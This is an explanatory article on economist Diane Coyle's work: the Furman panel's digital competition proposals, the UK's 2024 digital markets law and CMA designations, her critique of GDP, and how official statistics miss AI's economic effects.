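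The Digital Competition Expert Panel reasoned that because authorities had blocked no deals, they could not have blocked harmless ones by mistake, but might well have approved harmful ones. That record is good evidence that authorities had paid little attention, but much weaker evidence of harm, because many of the acquired firms were small and a buyer may want only their engineers or a single feature. The panel rejected a general presumption against digital mergers.

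In November 2025 a US judge ruled against the Federal Trade Commission, which wanted to undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The judge found that the commission had not shown that the company, now called Meta, still had a monopoly, given competition from TikTok and YouTube. The ruling counts against the panel's view of how entrenched the leaders were, though it does not settle whether the purchases did harm at the time.

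### Rules in advance

Ordinary competition law works after the event. An authority suspects a firm of abusing its position, investigates for years and may finally impose a fine, by which time the market may have tipped. The panel wanted a digital markets unit that would set rules beforehand, with three main jobs:

- **A code of conduct.** This would apply only to firms with strategic market status, which the panel defined as "enduring market power over a strategic bottleneck market". An app store is a bottleneck if developers have no other practical way to reach phone users. A rule might, for example, stop its owner from ranking its own apps above better ones.
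- **Data mobility and open standards.** People could take their data with them to a rival service, or use one service to reach people on another, as email users already can.
- **Data openness.** In some markets the unit could make a firm share anonymised or non-personal data with competitors, if lack of data was the main thing keeping them out.

The panel did not expect firms to do this voluntarily. Phone companies had let customers keep their numbers only when regulators required it. The panel's main model was Open Banking, under which the UK's nine largest financial institutions had to let customers share account data with other companies. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because bank records are fairly standard and belong to one customer, while a person's social media history includes other people's messages and photographs.

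The panel acknowledged that regulators know far less than the companies, move slowly and can end up serving the firms they oversee. It therefore wanted a narrow regime, with periodic checks on which firms still belonged in it.

Firms with strategic market status would have to tell the CMA about every acquisition they intended to make. Notification was otherwise voluntary. Coyle wrote that the CMA should also be able to consider a series of acquisitions together.

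### The balance of harms test

The panel's boldest proposal was a "balance of harms" approach to mergers, in which the CMA would weigh the size of each outcome as well as its probability. Under the existing test, a group such as the one Coyle chaired could block a merger only if it was more likely than not to lessen competition substantially. The panel thought this too cautious when the harm was unlikely but very large.

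Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose a platform wants to buy a start-up. There is a 30% chance that the start-up would have become a serious rival, in which case the merger costs consumers £1 billion. Otherwise, with a 70% chance, the merger benefits them by £200 million.

- Expected harm: 30% of £1 billion = £300 million
- Expected benefit: 70% of £200 million = £140 million

The existing test allows the merger because harm is the less likely outcome, but the balance of harms test blocks it because consumers lose £160 million on average. With these amounts, the balance of harms test would block the deal if the chance of harm were above one in six.

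The logic is sound, and people use it when they insure a house that will probably never burn down. But insurers have records of thousands of fires, whereas the CMA would be estimating the value of a rival that doesn't exist yet. A forecast that was too high by a little more than a factor of two would reverse the decision. If the harm in the example were £450 million instead of £1 billion, the expected harm would fall to £135 million and the merger should go ahead.

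This also makes the test unpredictable. Companies could not easily tell beforehand which deals would pass, and a court would struggle to check the CMA's figures. A tougher test might mean fewer start-ups, because many people invest in them hoping that a large company will buy them. The consultancy AlixPartners expressed a broader version of this worry about the report in the title *Unlocking digital competition… but locking up innovation?* The test would also sometimes approve a merger that was more likely than not to do harm, if there was a smaller chance of a very large benefit.

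The government did not adopt the Furman panel's proposal. In 2021 ministers consulted on a milder change, which would have let the CMA block deals by the most powerful digital firms on a lower probability of harm, but they dropped it the following year. The CMA did rewrite its guidance, as the panel had asked, and its *Merger Assessment Guidelines* acknowledge the Furman report as one of their sources.

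The existing test then proved less of an obstacle than the panel had feared. In November 2021 the CMA ordered Meta to sell Giphy, a library of animated images, partly because Giphy might have become a competitor in advertising. Meta appealed and won on procedural grounds, but it still had to sell Giphy.

### From the report to the 2024 Act

*Unlocking Digital Competition* (2019), a note by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, records that the panel's recommendations were not binding. Most of the main ones still became law, but slowly. The CMA carried out the study of digital advertising that the panel had called for, and in 2020 it recommended new rules for the largest platforms. A Digital Markets Unit opened inside the CMA in April 2021, but it had no new powers until Parliament passed the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act in May 2024. The digital rules took effect on 1 January 2025.

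| Panel's proposal, 2019 | Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 |
|---|---|
| Code of conduct for firms with strategic market status | The CMA writes conduct requirements for each designated firm |
| Data mobility, open standards and data openness | The CMA can require these where they would help competition |
| Notice of all intended acquisitions | Designated firms must report certain deals worth at least £25 million with a UK link |
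| Balance of harms test | Not included |

To designate a firm, the CMA must find that it has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance in a particular digital activity. The firm must also have annual turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. Designation lasts five years and is not a finding of wrongdoing. The CMA can fine a designated firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking its conduct requirements.

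The CMA made its first designation on 10 October 2025, for Google's general search service, which handles more than 90% of UK queries. Later that month it designated Apple and Google for their mobile platforms, which include operating systems, app stores and browsers. In January 2026 it proposed requiring Google to rank results fairly, make it easier to choose another search engine, and let publishers keep their work out of AI-written summaries. In February it proposed to accept commitments from Apple and Google on their app stores instead of imposing requirements straight away.

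The first designation came more than six and a half years after the report. The panel had complained that competition cases moved too slowly for digital markets, but its own remedy took longer than many of those cases. The European Union, which started later, had its rules for large platforms in force by March 2024. The British system is more flexible because the CMA can fit the rules to each firm, but each requirement takes time to design and the firm can dispute it.

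### Her later roles and writing

Coyle became an academic adviser to the CMA in 2021. Her Bennett School of Public Policy CV lists the role for 2021–22 and 2023–26. It also lists her membership of an academic advisory group at Google for 2025–26 and a research grant from Meta in 2022 for a project called "Progress in the Modern Economy".

In two 2025 articles, in the *Oxford Review of Economic Policy* and *Intereconomics*, Coyle treats competition policy and industrial policy as related choices for governments during structural change. The two can easily conflict. A government that wants a domestic AI industry may be tempted to back one company and let it buy its rivals, which competition authorities exist to prevent. The government can instead pay for computing facilities or data that many firms can use, which supports the industry without favouring one company. Coyle also wrote a 2025 report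 with David Eaves and others on the economics of shared digital infrastructure.

British ministers wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, and in January of that year they replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority with a former head of Amazon's UK business.

Coyle has also written a chapter with Hayane Dahmen, a former doctoral student of hers, on open-source generative AI and competition policy (2024). Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that other people can run and adapt the model. This spares a newcomer the huge cost of training its own. But the newcomer still needs chips, cloud computing and a way to reach customers, and a few large companies control much of the supply of each. Open models can therefore produce lively competition between applications without weakening those companies.

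When the CMA designated Google, it included the AI-written summaries in Google's search results but left out Gemini, Google's separate AI assistant. It kept that exclusion under review.

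## What has she argued as a professor about economic progress and AI?

Coyle did most of her work on digital markets while she was a university professor. According to her Bennett School of Public Policy CV, she held a chair in economics at Manchester from 2014 to 2018 and co-directed the university's policy unit. She then moved to Cambridge as its first Bennett Professor of Public Policy, according to *Diane Coyle*, an openDemocracy author note from shortly before the move.

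The Bennett Institute for Public Policy opened at Cambridge in 2018 with a donation from the Peter Bennett Foundation. Coyle directed it with the political scientist Michael Kenny. By 2021, she headed its research on progress and productivity. The institute became the Bennett School of Public Policy in 2025, and Coyle directs its new MPhil in Digital Policy.

### The case against relying on GDP

Coyle argues that governments use GDP, a framework from the 1940s, to judge an economy it no longer fits. The hosts of the Technology Policy Institute podcast *Beyond GDP, with Diane Coyle on Two Think Minimum* summarise her view that GDP has become a distorting lens. She is also fond of GDP in some ways, and called her 2014 book on it *A Brief but Affectionate History*. She told the newspaper La Vanguardia that everyone is navigating the digital economy "in the dark", according to the Bennett Institute's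 *Navigating the digital economy in the dark* (2026).

Some of her objections to GDP are unrelated to technology. In the Bennett Institute's *Measurements for a better future* (2019), Coyle pointed out that UK GDP, after inflation, had grown by almost a fifth since the depths of the financial crisis, while more people were using food banks and homelessness was rising. GDP also rises whenever people consume more, even if they are using up something their children will need.

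Other objections concern benefits people get for free. Wladawsky-Berger (2022), in a blog post about Coyle's work on measurement, quoted the point that "GDP captures only market transactions at the price of exchange". If someone would pay £20 a month for a map app but gets it free, that £20 of benefit is not counted in household spending.

A related problem comes from the production boundary, the line in national accounting between activity that counts towards GDP and activity that does not. A restaurant meal counts in full, but if a family cooks the same meal at home, only the ingredients count. In a 2019 article, *Do-it-yourself Digital*, Coyle wrote about how digital technology has moved a lot of work across this line, because people now do for themselves what they once paid a business to do.

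Suppose a traveller used to book a British holiday through an agent and now books it online. The amounts are invented.

| | Through an agent | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Train and hotel | £500 | £500 |
| Agent's fee | £50 | £0 |
| **Counted in GDP** | **£550** | **£500** |
| Traveller's own time (not counted) | None | 2 hours |

The trip is the same, but measured output is £50 lower. If the traveller values her time at £15 an hour, booking takes £30 worth of her time and saves her £50, so she is £20 better off.

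Total GDP need not fall, because she will probably spend the £50 on something else and the agent may find another job. But the figures now leave out her two hours of work. The reverse happened when more women took paid jobs and families began paying for childcare, which made growth look faster than it was.

This effect can't explain much of the slowdown in rich countries' productivity growth since the mid-2000s. The economist Chad Syverson showed in 2017 that even generous estimates of the value of free digital services were far smaller than the output the United States had lost to the slowdown.

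### Comprehensive wealth and time-use accounting

*The Measure of Progress* (2025) sets out two alternatives to GDP. The first grew out of an essay competition, the £125,000 Indigo Prize, which the investment company LetterOne offered in 2017 for ideas on measuring a modern economy. Coyle and Benjamin Mitra-Kahn, chief economist of Australia's intellectual property office, proposed improving GDP as an interim step, then replacing it with a small dashboard. ESCoE, a British research centre for economic statistics, reported that the dashboard would show people's access to six kinds of asset: physical property, nature, people's own skills, intellectual property, institutions and social ties, and financial wealth minus debts. Coyle and Mitra-Kahn shared the prize with a team led by Carol Corrado and Jonathan Haskel, who wanted better measurement of services and intangibles.

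LetterOne then paid for research at the Bennett Institute on how to measure such assets, starting with natural and social capital. By the time of the book, the idea of six assets had developed into comprehensive wealth, which measures an economy by everything it owns that will be useful later. Coyle includes infrastructure and data as well as nature, skills and social ties in a passage that Torrent quoted in the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya address.

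At its simplest, the change in wealth is the change in the quantity of each asset multiplied by its price, added up over all assets. If a country cuts down a forest, sells the timber for £10 million and saves all the money, GDP rises by roughly £10 million. But if the standing forest was worth £15 million, counting flood protection and clean air, the country is £5 million poorer.

The second alternative, time-use accounting, measures progress by how people spend the 24 hours in their day and what they gain from them. Coyle has worked on it since at least 2019 with the American economist Leonard Nakamura. It would record the traveller's two hours at the keyboard, which GDP omits. It also needs information on how people feel about their time, because spending less time on something is not always an improvement. Most people would like to spend less time renewing a passport, but a patient may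 be worse off if a nurse's visit takes half as long.

Defenders of GDP reply that it was not designed to measure welfare. Simon Kuznets, who built early national accounts for the United States, warned Congress in 1934 against using them that way. Coyle doesn't dispute this, but argues in the Bennett Institute article that politicians and officials judge policies by GDP anyway, and that "What is not measured is officially invisible". This is a good reason to publish other statistics but a weaker reason to replace GDP, because a finance ministry still needs to know how much market activity it can tax.

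The lack of reliable prices is a more serious problem. Clean air and trust between neighbours, for example, have no market price. Coyle replies that all statistics are imperfect and that not everything needs measuring. GDP also contains estimated prices, such as the rent homeowners would pay if they were their own tenants. But a wealth account would depend much more heavily on such estimates. If the forest was worth £8 million instead of £15 million, felling it made the country £2 million richer.

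A dashboard avoids some of this because nobody has to add the assets together. But Coyle wrote in 2019 that every dashboard meant to replace GDP had failed, because the international rules for national accounts work like a technical standard that all countries share. Her own prize essay had proposed a dashboard. She hoped the theory behind the six assets would persuade the people who write the rules.

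In an essay that did not win the Indigo Prize, Tom Forth, who runs a software company, argued that economists should do something more basic and use existing methods to produce GDP figures for local areas. He wrote that South Yorkshire's economy had been collapsing nearly as quickly as Greece's while economists celebrated Britain's success. Coyle also wants to know how growth is distributed between regions, so the two proposals conflict mainly over statisticians' time, and Forth's would be quicker to carry out.

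### What statistics miss about AI

AI could make cases like the traveller's much more common. In *Making AI Count*, a working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Coyle and Poquiz (2025) looked across the economy for what official figures would miss.

They first considered free use of ChatGPT. In May 2025, it had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users, so roughly 96% of users were adding nothing to measured household spending by using it.

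Business use of AI is also hard to measure. In two British surveys from 2023 and 2024, about one firm in five was using or testing AI, but the surveys did not record how much AI the firms used or what they spent on it. Even good spending figures would miss changes in how firms work. Coyle and Poquiz write that statistics on purchases during the Industrial Revolution would have shown more steam engines and cotton, but not the factory system. Detecting that would have required counting factories and urban textile workers.

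Job titles can hide the same kind of change. A newspaper might use AI to draft routine stories and keep fewer people to check and edit them. Official figures would show fewer "journalists and newspaper editors", but not that the remaining jobs had changed.

When AI saves resources, the gain is usually counted in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Qantas, for example, has used AI to plan flight routes that burn less fuel. Because this measure is a residual, it gives little idea of what caused the improvement.

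Measured output could even fall while people become better off. If a chatbot correctly tells a patient that a rash is harmless, nobody pays for an appointment. Coyle and Poquiz think AI may eventually raise total output overall, so they present such a fall mainly as a short-run risk.

The 2025 revision of the international accounting rules treats data as an asset and recommends valuing it by what it cost to produce. But old records can become much more valuable when AI can use them. The value of the data then depends on the value of the AI services, which depend on the data.

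Coyle and Poquiz suggest many new sources of information, including these:

| What statistics miss | Possible source |
|---|---|
| Which AI services firms buy | Administrative or transaction records |
| How work is changing | Survey questions about tasks, and records of time use at work |
| Faster or reorganised production | Audits of firms' workflows |
| Energy used abroad to run AI | Trade and production tables covering several countries |
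| The value of data | Standardised prices on data exchanges |
| Changes in household work | App and smart-device records |

Some of these would be hard to collect. In October 2023 Britain's statistics office suspended the estimates based on its main labour market survey because too few people were answering, and longer questionnaires would not help. Technology companies own much of the rest. Coyle and Poquiz hope the companies will share it with statistical agencies, though the public would then be judging AI partly on evidence from the companies that sell it.

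Corrado (2025), Coyle's fellow prizewinner, called the paper thoughtful in her *Review of “Making AI Count”* and stressed the need for statistics by business function. These would show, for example, what firms in any industry spend on design or logistics.

### Fundamental but small

Coyle's most ambitious claim about AI is that people will eventually stop thinking of the economy as an AI economy. She made it in a debate and published it with the Bennett School of Public Policy as *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* on 3 December 2026.

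Coyle asks readers to imagine a monk copying manuscripts in 1450, who might have expected printing to become the main source of economic growth. Printing changed Europe profoundly, but today it makes up 0.5% of UK GDP, and electricity generation makes up about 2%. Both became cheap, and people moved on to other problems. She cites William Nordhaus's finding that an hour of good reading light took three hours of work to pay for in the mid-nineteenth century and less than half a second in the late twentieth.

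Coyle expects that if AI makes many cognitive tasks equally cheap, their share of the economy will shrink and whatever remains scarce will become relatively more valuable. She argues that growth comes from meeting human needs, so economic value is "a moral metric, not a technical one". She complains that most economic studies of AI examine how much more people could produce, with little attention to what they would want it for.

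Whether AI's share shrinks depends on how much more of it people use as the price falls. Suppose the price drops by 90% and spending starts at £100:

- Use triples: £100 × 0.1 × 3 = £30
- Use rises tenfold: £100 × 0.1 × 10 = £100
- Use rises twentyfold: £100 × 0.1 × 20 = £200

Spending shrinks in the first case and doubles in the last. AI's share of the economy would still fall in the last case if the economy more than doubled over the same period.

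Printing and electricity suit Coyle's argument because their great expansion is over, but computing fits it less well. The price of computing collapsed in the second half of the twentieth century, yet American businesses spent a growing share of national income on computers and software because they kept finding new uses for them. AI may follow the same path for decades, even if Coyle is right in the end.

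Her article cites growth scenarios from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modelled the US economy to 2030 under three sets of assumptions, without saying how likely each was.

| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, % a year | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
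| Unemployment, % | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Capital's share of income, % | 40.0 | 40.6 | 43.9 | 54.8 |

The model is closer to Coyle's argument than readers of her criticism might expect. Korinek and colleagues assume that tasks complement one another, so a firm that gets cheap contract reviews still needs people to negotiate the contracts. With their figures, a 90% fall in the price of a task multiplies its use relative to total output by only about 3.2 and cuts its share of spending by about two-thirds. This is close to the tripling case above.

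But in the extreme scenario, AI takes over so many tasks that the owners of capital, including the owners of AI systems, receive more than half of all income. Total labour income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI. So the division of income can change greatly even if each automated task accounts for only a small share of spending.

The extreme scenario also assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people, which is the main threat to Coyle's historical argument. A printing press could not write, edit or sell books, so people found work doing those things. AI might do both the old jobs and the new ones. Past experience supports Coyle's argument, though less so recently. Korinek and colleagues cite research finding that new tasks for American workers roughly kept up with automation between 1947 and 1987, but appeared at only about half the rate of automation over the next thirty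 years.

Coyle expects people to value trust, human authenticity and things made by hand more. That is plausible for teaching, care or live music, where the person is often part of what the customer wants, but less so for designing a drug or planning a delivery route. Growth could then still depend on human needs, as she says, without providing much work for humans.

### Business relationships

In her October 2026 paper *The business of business is relationships*, Coyle gives a fuller account of where value might go. She divides firms' intangibles into two groups. Knowledge capital is written down or encoded, and a firm can sell it. Organisational intangibles are the know-how in a firm's relationships with employees, suppliers and customers, which is hard to write down, copy or sell. She predicts that firms adopting AI will get their lasting advantage from these relationships.

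According to slides she presented in January 2026, the idea came to her at a conference the previous July, when an executive from the computer maker Dell described the company's supply chain as its key intangible asset. *Is Generative AI coming for intangibles* (Coyle, 2026) lists data, brands and standard software as knowledge capital, and management skills, supply chains and custom software as organisational capital. A competitor that buys the same software as Dell still can't buy its years of dealings with suppliers.

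The same slides contain a good objection to her prediction. Generative AI may learn some of the know-how that firms have never managed to write down. If it does, custom software and market analysis could join the group of things anyone can buy. Coyle leaves open which group AI agents belong in. Firms would probably still keep some of the advantage they get from relationships. A supplier's willingness to serve an old customer first during a shortage depends on past conduct and expected future business, and a rival doesn't acquire either by learning how the customer works.

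In *AI Will Transform Business, Not Just Jobs* (Coyle, 2026), she urged company leaders to think about how AI could improve their organisations, because most public debate was about job losses.

### Who should shape AI

Coyle has written less about how governments should control AI. She was the last of 19 authors on *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The authors are listed roughly in order of contribution and did not all agree with every claim, so the paper is a poor guide to her own opinions.

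In a 2020 article in *Science*, Coyle and the machine-learning researcher Adrian Weller argue that using machine learning in sensitive areas of policy will force policymakers to be more explicit about their values. Politicians often reach agreement by leaving their aims vague, but someone has to tell a machine-learning system what to optimise. A council using such a system to allocate housing, for example, would have to decide how much weight to give a year on the waiting list compared with a child's poor health.

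In her May 2026 speech in Barcelona, which the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya published, Coyle said that everyone should understand and shape AI's role in society, not just an educated elite or "a small number of brilliant and affluent men in the tech companies". She wanted universities to help, but warned that many people without degrees now see universities as remote, and that academics would have to start by listening to these people.
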